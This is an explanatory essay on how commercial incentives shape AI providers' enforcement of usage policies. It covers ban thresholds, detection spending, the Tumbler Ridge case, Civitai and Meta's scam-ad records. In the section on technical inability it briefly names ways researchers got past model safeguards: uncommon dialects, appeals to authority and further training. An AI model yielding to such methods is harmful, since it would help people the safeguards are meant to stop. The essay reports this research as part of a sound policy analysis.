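# Commercial incentives and weak enforcement of AI usage policies

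## What a usage policy is and how a provider enforces it

A usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, is an AI company's binding rules for what people may do with its models. A typical policy forbids weapons development, fraud, harassment and sexual material involving children, and lets the company restrict or close the account of anyone who breaks it. The provider (the company that develops the model and offers it to others) writes the rules and decides how strictly to enforce them. The rules apply both to individuals who use a chatbot and to business customers, meaning the companies and public bodies that base their own products or work on the provider's model.

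Enforcing a rule costs a provider more than publishing it. Detecting violations takes staff and computing power, and closing an account may mean losing income. Much of the harm from a violation falls on outsiders, such as the person a scammer robs, who has no contract with the provider and usually doesn't know which model the scammer used. A provider that considers only its own finances therefore has a reason to enforce its rules less than the public would want. It is harder to establish whether a particular provider acts on that reason. That depends on what the rules cover, what happens when someone breaks one, and how much of the use the provider can see.

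### Rules for users and rules for models

Providers also write rules for how the model behaves, such as which requests it should refuse, and train the model to follow them. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, calls these model behaviour policies. They are one way to build a usage policy into the model, but the two differ. Many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate impolite text. A user can also break the usage policy while the model behaves as its developer intended, for example when a fraudster asks for a well-written letter from a landlord who does not exist. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the company's Claude models, having an output blocked by safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation. Because a provider loses a customer by banning them but not by refusing a request, frequent refusals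 are poor evidence that a provider readily bans users.

Klyman coded the usage policies of 30 developers line by line, as they stood in April 2024, and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute's, in the United Arab Emirates, only 6. The gaps are narrower than these counts suggest, because all 30 policies prohibited illegal content in general. More policies explicitly restricted misinformation or disinformation (26) than child sexual abuse material and related harm to children (21). Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm.

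Developers disclosed much less about enforcement. Of 14 developers in a related transparency index, 10 gave some general details, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether they gave users reasons. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. In an earlier post under the same title, Klyman reported that in 2023 only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. Klyman also observed that publishing a policy costs a firm nothing if it does not invest in enforcing it.

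The rules have since changed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits violence, weapons development, fraud, malicious hacking, real-money gambling, political campaigning, and automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing or employment without human review. Anthropic's current policy, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* dates to 12 November 2026, has similar bans on weapons and fraud, and it forbids a long list of surveillance uses. It prohibits sexually explicit content in general, while OpenAI's list specifically names sexual violence, non-consensual material and anything involving minors. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers.

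Both policies also restrict using a model's outputs to train other models. OpenAI justifies its ban on training substitutes on safety grounds, saying that capabilities can transfer without the safeguards. But violations are also likely to harm the provider itself, so it has a strong incentive to enforce the rule. The suspicion of weak enforcement applies mainly to rules that protect other people.

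### One violation, from detection to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes an enforcement process that starts with automatic detection and can end with a report to the police. OpenAI applied an earlier version of this process to the account of a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Because of the killings, the case has become public in unusual detail.

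Providers use several tools to detect violations. Classifiers score content for signs of a violation, and hash-matching compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. OpenAI also uses blocklists and reasoning models. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists reports from users and outsiders as another way it learns of possible violations. OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, according to a letter that O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, sent to the Canadian AI minister after the killings.

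A flag sends the account to trained reviewers. They look at the exchange, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, then dismiss the case as low risk, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. Reviewers depend heavily on what the software flags. For child exploitation, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes expert review as happening only when a classifier flags potential abuse.

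The provider then has to set a ban threshold, which is how probable a violation must look before it removes the account. OpenAI's description gives no figure for this threshold, and human reviewers may well apply it as a judgement rather than a number. Automated systems need a more explicit threshold. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, a short statement for the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, mentions "rules and thresholds that we continually refine" as the basis for automated actions and reviews. A provider that raises its threshold bans fewer innocent users but lets more violators stay, and it can do so without changing its published policy.

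OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account. It can impose milder sanctions, such as warnings and limits on access, and it considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations when choosing one. In October 2026 it also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to fixate on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). A ban can extend to the same person's other accounts. OpenAI tries to detect attempts to open new ones, but it did not discover the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator's second account until the perpetrator's name became public.

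Users who think OpenAI has sanctioned them by mistake can appeal, and OpenAI reverses the sanction if the appeal succeeds. Appeals correct wrongful sanctions but not missed violations, because no one appeals when a violation is missed and its victims may never learn that an AI model was involved. Reports from outsiders are the closest equivalent to an appeal for those victims.

The threshold for referring a case to the authorities is higher. OpenAI investigates potentially serious cases further and notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many users or conversations the referrals involved. Child sexual abuse material is handled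 separately because US law requires providers to report it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI did not refer the Tumbler Ridge account. O'Leary wrote that the company had seen no credible and imminent planning in June 2025, and that under its revised criteria it would refer the same account today. The German broadcaster DW reported that chief executive Sam Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. Victims and their families have sued. According to the Korean legal column by 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the plaintiffs allege that safety staff recommended telling the police and that executives chose to ban the account instead. OpenAI maintains that the case did not meet its referral standard and denies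 that particular executives took part in the decision. No court has yet established who decided or on what grounds. O'Leary's letter does show that the referral threshold was OpenAI's choice, since the company has changed it.

### Where the provider sees little or nothing

Enforcement depends on the provider having access to what users do, and providers of downloadable models have almost no such access. They publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, and anyone can then run a copy on their own machines. Twelve of the 30 developers Klyman studied released their main model this way. They had few means of monitoring later use. Their legal position was also doubtful, because many of these policies rely on copyright licences and it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. Even so, their policies listed an average of 24.5 prohibited uses, compared with 20 for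 closed developers. One of Klyman's explanations is that a developer gives up less by banning a use when it cannot enforce the ban.

When a cloud company resells a model, the provider's rules may still apply, but the reseller may do the monitoring. Anthropic's policy expressly covers people who reach Claude through cloud companies and authorised resellers. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and does its own checks. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, customers usually get a chance to explain or remedy a confirmed problem before they risk suspension, and those approved for "modified" monitoring are exempt from human review. Klyman doubted in 2024 that resellers had the expertise or systems to enforce a different policy for every developer whose models they carried, and found little evidence that they were trying. OpenAI now requires intermediaries to get its approval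 before they give third parties direct access to its models.

Some business customers have a contract term called zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs. OpenAI normally keeps logs of activity on its programming interface for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Customers with zero data retention can keep their content out of those logs, and in return OpenAI makes them responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. Automated checks still run, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing checks evaluate each interaction on its own and that staff cannot review the content. This makes it much harder to catch someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. OpenAI does keep images for manual review if a classifier flags them as possible child sexual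 abuse material.

Providers can narrow this gap. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic was stricter at first. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that business customers had to accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule also applied to customers with zero data retention on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, although Anthropic has since made some organisations eligible to use Fable without retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page also announces an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. A provider cannot see how its model is used on someone else's computer, whereas a provider that signs a zero-retention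 contract has agreed not to look, in exchange for a term that helps sell the product.

### Under-enforcement and over-enforcement

A provider under-enforces a published rule when it acts against fewer violations than it could at reasonable cost, counting harm to outsiders. It is not under-enforcing if the only violations it ignores are ones that would cost more to catch than the harm they do. The term applies whatever the reason, whether money, carelessness or poor management.

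A change in the written rule can look like weak enforcement from outside. Klyman notes that OpenAI deleted its prohibition on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces possible. OpenAI's changelog describes that month's update as an effort to be clearer and more specific to each service. In 2025 Anthropic replaced its blanket ban on political content with narrower restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, while Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added prohibitions on hacking. A provider may loosen a rule for commercial reasons, and the public may object, but allowing what the policy now permits is not a failure to enforce it. Enforcement has to be judged against the text in force at the time, including any exception the customer holds.

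A provider may also be technically unable to detect the violation. Klyman cites researchers who got past safeguards by using uncommon dialects, appealing to authority or training the model further. No provider stops all such attempts. Inability is a weaker excuse when the provider has not paid for a better detector that exists, or has agreed by contract not to see the data. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed the second Tumbler Ridge account, and it is not publicly known whether a reasonably priced improvement would have caught that person.

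A provider can also choose to enforce its policy lightly for good reasons. Close monitoring intrudes on the privacy of the users whose conversations are reviewed, and a strict reading of a rule can block useful work. Klyman cites Meta's policy for Llama 2, which banned dangerous activities related to operating "heavy machinery" and could plausibly have applied to a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands. Bans on drug-related content can hinder social services that try to reduce the harm of drug use. A provider that leaves such users alone may be enforcing sensibly, or it may equally be using privacy or openness as an excuse to keep paying customers. Determining which is true requires evidence about what enforcement costs the provider and when its decisions change.

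Over-enforcement, the opposite error, means imposing sanctions that do more harm to users and legitimate work than they prevent. The clearest example is a wrongful ban, in which a provider bans someone who broke no rule.

A provider can wrongly ban some users and miss actual violators at the same time. In an invented example, 100,000 accounts discuss firearms in a month, and 100 of them break the rule on violence. A classifier flags 500 accounts, 60 of them correctly. If the provider bans all 500, it bans 440 people wrongly and still misses 40 violators. If it raises the threshold so that the classifier flags only 100 accounts, 30 of them correctly, wrongful bans fall to 70 but missed violators rise to 70. To reduce both errors, the provider has to pay for a better classifier or more careful human review. The two errors can also affect different people, for instance when a provider bans individual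 users based on a crude filter but lets a business customer's traffic through with no human review.

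## Working out what enforcement costs the provider

When a provider suspects that an account is breaking its rules, it can close the account and give up the income, or leave it open and risk the consequences. A provider that considers only its own finances will choose whichever it expects to cost less. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the account is breaking the rules.
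- *R* is the revenue the provider expects from the account, less the cost of serving it.
- *F* is the extra cost to the provider of a wrongful ban, such as handling the appeal and answering bad publicity.
- *L* is the loss the provider itself bears if a violator stays, such as fines, lawsuits and the departure of other customers.

### The ban threshold

A ban costs the provider R whether or not the user broke a rule. It costs a further F if the user is innocent, which has probability 1 − p. Leaving the account open costs L, but only if the user is a violator. Banning therefore pays when

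pL > R + (1 − p)F

Moving the terms with p to the left gives p(L + F) > R + F, so the ban threshold is

(R + F) / (L + F)

The table works this out for some invented accounts, with F at $50 throughout.

| Revenue from the account (R) | Loss if a violator stays (L) | Ban threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $250 (provider's own loss) | 50% |
| $200 | $250 (provider's own loss) | 83% |
| $250 or more | $250 (provider's own loss) | No ban at any probability |
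| $100 | $950 (with $700 of outside harm) | 15% |
| $200 | $950 (with $700 of outside harm) | 25% |

Suppose a reviewer thinks two accounts are each 60% likely to be running a scam. Despite the same evidence, the provider gains by banning the account worth $100 and keeping the one worth $200. Once an account brings in as much as a violation would cost the provider, banning it isn't profitable even if the violation is certain.

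If each violator who stays also does $700 of harm to outsiders, a provider that had to count that harm would ban the $100 account once the chance that it was a violator reached 15%. The provider gains by keeping accounts between 15% and 50%, but the public would want it to ban them.

The 15% figure is rough because it treats the provider's lost revenue as a full cost to society. A banned user keeps the $100, and an innocent one may spend it on a rival service that is nearly as good. If society loses only $20 of the $100, the threshold falls to 7%. But F covers only the provider's costs, and a wrongly banned user may lose files or a tool needed for work. Adding $200 for those losses to the original calculation raises the threshold to 29%. The public's preferred threshold is uncertain, but it is well below 50% in all three calculations.

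L is also an average over all violations, including those that never cause the provider trouble. If a scam costs the provider $1,000 when someone traces it to the provider's model, and that happens one time in four, L is $250. Larger fines or better tracing would raise L. L may be close to zero for harms that victims can rarely connect to a particular model.

Providers probably don't write out this calculation for each account, but some companies do set explicit thresholds. Meta's threshold for advertisers it suspected of fraud was reportedly 95%. The formula also assumes that a ban keeps the violator out. If the violator returns with a new account, the ban prevents less than L, and the provider may also lose less than R.

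### Spending on detection

The threshold matters only for accounts the provider has noticed, and the provider also chooses how hard to look for violators. With the original numbers (R = $100, F = $50, L = $250), banning a real violator saves the provider L − R, or $150. It should therefore keep paying for detection until finding one more violator costs $150. The public, which also counts the $700 of outside harm, would want it to keep looking until the cost reached $850.

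Suppose a better classifier would let the provider ban 1,000 more violators a year, with 100 more wrongful bans. The provider gains $150,000 from the correct bans and loses $15,000 on the wrongful ones, so the classifier is worth $135,000 a year to the provider. If outside harm is counted, it is worth $835,000. If it costs $400,000 a year to run, the provider won't buy it, and the public is worse off.

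The classifier is worth even less when the accounts are more valuable. If each account brings in $200, the provider's gain falls to $25,000. If R is at least as large as L, the provider would not ban the violators it found, so the classifier would be worthless to the provider even if it were free. Knowing about violations can also create legal trouble. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, for example, concern what OpenAI did after its system had flagged the account.

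When a provider says it could not detect a violation, an auditor needs to know which detectors the provider considered, what they cost and why it rejected them.

### Evidence from social media

*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about detection with a theoretical model of a social media platform. The model places users on a scale from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are. Extreme users get more out of posting, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform chooses a cutoff and removes everything above it. A stricter cutoff drives away extreme users but can attract moderate ones.

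The best cutoff depends on how the platform earns money. One that sells advertising wants as many users as possible, while one that sells subscriptions also cares how much each user will pay. When they moderate at all, the advertising platform sets its cutoff at √(2v) and the subscription platform at √(2v/3), where v is the value a user gets from reading agreeable posts. At v = 0.25, as in one of Liu and colleagues' charts, the advertising platform removes posts above 0.71 and the subscription platform removes posts above 0.41. Using the same chart's value for users' desire to post, a planner maximising users' welfare would choose about 0.61, so the advertising platform is too lenient and the subscription platform too strict. Liu and colleagues also found that the planner would be less likely than either company to moderate at all, so a profit motive can also lead to over-enforcement.

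In Liu and colleagues' model, an advertising platform may prefer an inaccurate filter even when a perfect one is free, because the inaccurate one lets more extreme users stay and adds to the audience. This happens when having a post removed bothers users only a little. A subscription platform always prefers the better filter, since it can charge more for a more pleasant site. Parts of the proofs of these results rely on numerical searches. Liu and colleagues also compared the written policies of 103 real platforms and found that those with advertising tended to have less restrictive rules, but they don't regard this as conclusive.

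The model probably makes the incentives of AI providers look better than they are. On a social network, the people who dislike extreme posts are users, and the platform loses money if they leave. Someone who pays for a chatbot doesn't see other users' conversations, and the victim of a scam may not be a customer. Catching more scammers therefore may not let an AI provider charge subscribers more. Even the planner in the model considers only the welfare of users, so the comparison leaves out harm to anyone else.

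Experiments can test whether stricter moderation costs a platform money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people in the United States to install a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter (now X) and YouTube for six weeks from about half of the participants, chosen at random. Text counted as toxic if a classifier estimated that at least about three in ten people would call it toxic. The platforms' software could not detect the change, so it did not adjust what it offered.

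The extension hid about 7% of what the treated users would have seen and lowered the average toxicity of their feeds by 73%. Time on Facebook fell by 9.2% and on YouTube by 6.8%, while the change on Twitter was too small to distinguish from chance. Facebook offered these users 27% fewer adverts, and Twitter about 6% fewer, though the statistical support for the Twitter figure is weaker. These figures include any adverts that the extension hid, so the fall reflects less use of the sites. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate the lost revenue at only $440 across all users, but a similar percentage loss across a whole platform would be serious for its owner.

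Treated users also spent 22% more time on a group of 38 other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that tightens its moderation alone may therefore lose users to less strict rivals, and it would lose fewer if they all tightened their rules together. The treated users' own posts also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

The experiment was limited to desktop browsers, and most participants came through Twitter adverts. Under another common way of calculating the margin of error, the overall fall in use is significant only at the 10% level, although the evidence for the fall on Facebook is stronger. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, which supports the main finding. In the abstract of a May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still conclude that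 platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement.

Other experiments suggest that the trade-off depends on the method. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, using a browser extension that could add posts as well as rearrange them. More than 9,000 people kept it installed for at least a week, and the altered feeds reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and the most prolific posters, and more to constructive discussion. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. Neither result contradicts the finding on advertisements, because the first concerns polarisation rather than toxicity and the second concerns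 enjoyment rather than revenue. But a company that changes what it promotes may lose less than one that only removes content. An AI provider might similarly lose less by restricting one feature than by closing an account.

Hiding content may also prevent less harm than the fall in exposure suggests. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which treated users saw significantly fewer toxic posts, but the number they shared did not fall as much, so part of the demand for such posts remained.

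These experiments don't give a value of R for an AI provider, because they changed what people read and banned no one. They show that a company can lose business by enforcing a rule that most people would support, and that a loss measured under one method of enforcement doesn't prove that every method would cost as much.

### When enforcement pays

Some violators cost the provider money, which gives it a financial reason to ban them. Someone who uses a stolen card brings in no lasting revenue, because the bank can reverse the payment, and the provider still has to pay for the computing power. If R is minus $30, the threshold in the earlier example drops from 50% to 7%. A person who resells access to a single subscription takes sales from the provider, and a competitor who copies a model by training on its outputs may take far more. In both cases L is large and most of the harm falls on the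 provider. Banning free users can also cost the provider little, unless it expects them to start paying or earns advertising income from them.

Business customers can encourage or hinder enforcement. A bank, for instance, might cancel a large contract to avoid being associated with a provider whose models criminals are known to use. The risk of losing that contract adds to L. But business customers also ask for zero data retention, which makes violations harder to detect.

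Advertisers could also punish lax enforcement, but the evidence that they do so for long is weak. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point to Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, when many advertisers reported concerns about appearing next to harmful content. The average price of a thousand advert views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Many things affect average prices, and the researchers treat this evidence as anecdotal.

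Payment companies have had a more visible effect. Civitai, a US website where people share and customise image-generating models, changed its rules several times in 2025 to keep or regain card payments. It mainly hosts models made by others, but it writes usage rules and earns money from people who may break them, as an AI provider does. Users buy its virtual currency, Buzz, and spend it on generating images or on "bounties", rewards for anyone who makes a requested model or image.

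Civitai had struggled to enforce its rules before the payment companies intervened. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 for *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. They confirmed that 323 asked for images or models of real people, and 289 of those targeted women. Civitai prohibited such requests in August 2024, but they continued to appear. The site also had a standard notice that only non-sexual images of real people were allowed. It was missing from 42% of the sexually explicit requests for real people (only 10 of 24), compared with 14% of the others.

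The bounties were probably not lucrative enough to explain the weak enforcement. Explicit bounties of all kinds paid out about $13,800 over the whole period, and other bounties paid out about $13,500. Both figures are minimums because some users paid each other privately. Civitai may have been protecting the wider income it earned from people who came for sexual content. It may equally have put little effort into enforcement because missed violations had few consequences for it. Ghosh and colleagues could not observe Civitai's internal decisions.

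Missing prohibited content became more costly for Civitai in spring 2025. In April, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site had banned several kinds of sexual content and content depicting self-harm after pressure from payment companies. It also stopped people from earning money on content showing real people. Its card processor was not satisfied and stopped serving the site on 22 May. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) said the company would still keep the new rules because specialist payment companies required them before they would begin talks.

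Two days after first publishing that explanation, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. *Policy Update* (2025) called the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual AI Porn Ecosystem* reported that Civitai also attributed the change partly to AI regulation in the United States and Europe.

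A payment company can make L very large because it can cut off card income from every account, including those that broke no rule. The provider then has a reason to remove anything that might cause offence. Civitai's ban on pictures of real people covered harmless ones as well as sexual ones. Payment companies also act on their own worries, which may differ from what harms outsiders, and they don't always enforce their own rules. 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes WishTender* reported that Stripe had processed payments for Civitai despite a policy against supporting adult content.

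Much of the banned material moved elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai users had copied more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, in an organised effort to preserve them. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found that many models designed for harmful uses appeared on an archive site called CivArchive on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its policy. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. That does not prove that Civitai ignored its new rules, because Wang and colleagues counted a model as harmful if any of seven major sites restricted its purpose, and Civitai permitted some of those purposes.

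A ban prevents less outside harm when violators can move to another site. If half of the $700 in the earlier example would occur anyway, the public's preferred threshold rises from 15% to 23%, but enforcement is still worthwhile at that level. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that obstacles reduce harm even when determined users can get around them. They compare OpenAI's DALL-E 2, an image generator with filters and account suspensions, with Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released for anyone to download in 2022. They know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of specific individuals, while versions of Stable Diffusion became common tools for doing so. The comparison is imperfect because abusers had little reason to struggle with DALL-E 2 once they could download Stable Diffusion.

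Civitai eventually found a way to accept card payments without giving up its adult business. In October 2025, it turned Civitai Green, its version without explicit content, into a separate site that accepted cards (Civitai, 2025). The main site, which it called "freedom-first", continued to offer explicit image generation to users who paid with a particular type of Buzz.

### Four tests of a commercial motive

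Weak enforcement alone doesn't show that a provider is protecting its revenue, because careless providers and those with poor technology also miss violations. But carelessness wouldn't obviously make a provider more lenient with valuable accounts, or make its enforcement weak in one country but not another. If money is the cause, the threshold formula predicts particular patterns, which an investigator with access to the provider's records can look for.

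To test whether a provider is more lenient with valuable accounts, the investigator takes accounts that its classifier or reviewers rated as equally likely to be violating the same rule, then checks whether those that brought in more money were banned less often. Comparing ban rates without matching the level of suspicion would be misleading, because large customers may break the rules less often.

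A business account may also serve thousands of innocent people, so a wrongful ban would do more damage. If F rises from $50 to $400 in the original example, the threshold rises from 50% to 77% with no change in revenue. It therefore helps to compare accounts with similar numbers of users but different spending, or to compare how the same customers were treated before and after they moved to a more expensive plan. Some leniency towards valuable accounts might still be defensible, since doubling the revenue in the table raises the threshold from 15% to 25% when outside harm counts in full, but keeping a valuable account that is 60% likely to belong to a scammer is much harder to defend.

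**Is enforcement stricter in countries where regulators can impose fines?** A scam does roughly the same damage to its victim in any country, but it costs the provider more where a regulator can impose a fine. If the prospect of a fine raises L from $250 to $550 in one country, the threshold falls to 25% there and stays at 50% elsewhere. The best evidence would be enforcement that changes when a law takes effect, and only where that law applies, while the written policy stays the same.

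Some differences between countries have innocent explanations. Classifiers may work better in some languages, privacy law may limit monitoring, and the same material may be legal in one country and illegal in another. Obeying a new law is also not misconduct. But if a provider introduces an effective safeguard in one country within weeks of a law, it is difficult to argue that the safeguard was technically impossible in other countries. The provider would have to show that the safeguard costs more or works less well there.

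**Are rules that protect the provider enforced harder than rules that protect outsiders?** If an account that copies the provider's model would cost it $2,000, the threshold for a ban is only a 7% chance that the account is breaking the rules, compared with 50% for the scammer in the original example. Klyman found that developers also use their policies to keep competitors and particular industries from using their models. An investigator can compare the two kinds of rule by the level of suspicion that triggers a ban, the time the provider takes to act and the number of staff assigned. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison, because providers disclose so little about enforcement.

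A difference in the number of bans isn't enough to show that commercial incentives affected enforcement, because some abuses that hurt the provider may be easier to detect than abuses that hurt other people. Copying a model may require a conspicuously large number of requests, and banks tell merchants about stolen cards, whereas a harassment victim may never contact the provider. The provider's handling of cases it had already found is more informative. If it closed accounts for suspected copying on moderate evidence but demanded near certainty before closing accounts for fraud against the public, difficulty of detection would not explain the difference.

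The most direct evidence that commercial incentives weakened enforcement would be that the provider withdrew effective measures because they reduced revenue or drove away users, since it would already have shown that it could prevent the violations. The investigator needs records from before the decision that show how far the measure reduced violations, how much revenue or how many users the provider lost, and what reason managers gave for ending it. Without the managers' reason, the timing may suggest a motive but can't establish one.

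A provider may withdraw an effective measure for good reasons, such as too many wrongful bans or a replacement that works as well. Both reasons can be checked. If wrongful bans were the problem, the provider should have measured them before deciding and tried to reduce them, for instance by adding human review. If it had a replacement, violations should not have risen after the switch. Projects that managers rejected before launch deserve the same scrutiny, because a provider that expects a safeguard to cost too much may stop it before it produces any results.

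## Learning from social media companies' internal records

All four tests require records that companies normally keep private. In late 2025 the news agency Reuters reported on leaked records from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The articles won a Pulitzer Prize for Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham, and The Pulitzer Prizes have republished them. The records cover about four years and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. They mostly concern advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and other things that Meta's own rules forbid.

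Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, objected that the documents "present a selective view". That may well be true, since a leak never contains a company's full records. In his published replies, Stone disputed what several documents meant but did not call any of them fake.

### Meta's records on scam advertising

Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. A narrower group of "higher risk" ads, which showed clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of them every day. In May 2025, its safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States.

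Stone called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a better one. According to The Media Leader, a Meta executive later said that "real scams" might have accounted for 3–4% of revenue in 2024. That is $5–7 billion, close to what Meta's staff had estimated for the higher-risk ads alone, so the disagreement is mainly about the wider category of ads behind the 10.1% figure.

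Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. Meta banned an advertiser only when that estimate was at least 95%. Suspicious advertisers below the threshold had to pay more. From 2024, Meta added a "penalty" to its ad auctions that made it harder for suspected scammers to win. As a result, Meta sold fewer scam ads but earned more from each one. Stone said the aim was to reduce scams, and that tests had found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall.

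The team that vetted questionable advertisers also had a revenue guardrail, an internal limit on how much revenue Meta could lose to enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's other plans give his account some support, because executives wanted to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would be difficult under a company-wide limit of 0.15%. The team's limit may still have been firm if other teams had their own allowances, or if Meta expected honest advertisers to buy much of the freed ad space. If it was firm, it was also tight, since $135 million is less than 4% of the $3.5 billion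 that Meta earned every six months from scam ads it thought carried a higher legal risk.

Meta also did little about scams that users reported. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. The staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. Scammers don't pay Meta to send messages, so the figure is better evidence of neglect than of Meta protecting its advertising income, although Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* cites it in a passage about reported ads.

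The neglect still harmed users. Reuters describes a hacker who took over a Canadian air force recruiter's account in 2024 and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account before taking it down. By then one former colleague had lost C$40,000 and at least four others had lost money. Meta declined to comment on the case, but Stone said that the company had greatly increased the number of staff working on scam ads and that user reports of such ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Some of that fall could come from users who no longer bother to report scam ads, but the records don't show whether it does.

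Some of the harmful ads Meta left up did not violate its written policy, which failed to cover some common frauds. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% violated the policy. The rest included offers of 80% off a designer brand and job ads from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies. A regulator who asked only whether Meta enforced its policy would have missed this gap.

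### Two readings of the 95% threshold

The ban threshold, (R + F) / (L + F), depends on the revenue from the account (R), the extra cost of a wrongful ban (F) and the company's own loss if a violator stays (L). Knowing that the threshold is 95% is not enough to work out all three, because very different companies could have the same threshold, as these invented figures show.

| What the company cares about | R | F | L | Ban threshold |
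|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans only | $0 | $1,900 | $100 | 95% |
| Lost revenue only | $1,000 | $0 | $1,053 | 95% |
| Both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,105 | 95% |

If Meta ignores revenue, F must be 19 times L, which means Meta treats banning an honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer in place. That isn't absurd, because a small shop that finds most of its customers through Instagram could go out of business after a mistaken ban.

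If revenue is Meta's only reason to keep a scammer, the revenue from that scammer (R) must be 95% of the loss the scammer causes Meta (L). A scammer who pays Meta $1,000 would then cost it about $1,053 in fines, complaints and lost goodwill, so Meta would gain only about $53 by acting, even when it is sure of the fraud.

Neither calculation includes victims' losses. A scammer who keeps buying ads presumably takes more from victims than the ads cost, so $1,000 of revenue from a scammer suggests at least $1,000 of harm to victims. Adding that $1,000 to L lowers the threshold to 49% for the company that cares only about revenue, 63% for the one that cares only about wrongful bans (if its scammer also spends $1,000), and 64% for the one that cares about both. Including honest advertisers' losses from wrongful bans would raise all these thresholds, but F might have to be very large before a 95%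 threshold was right for the public.

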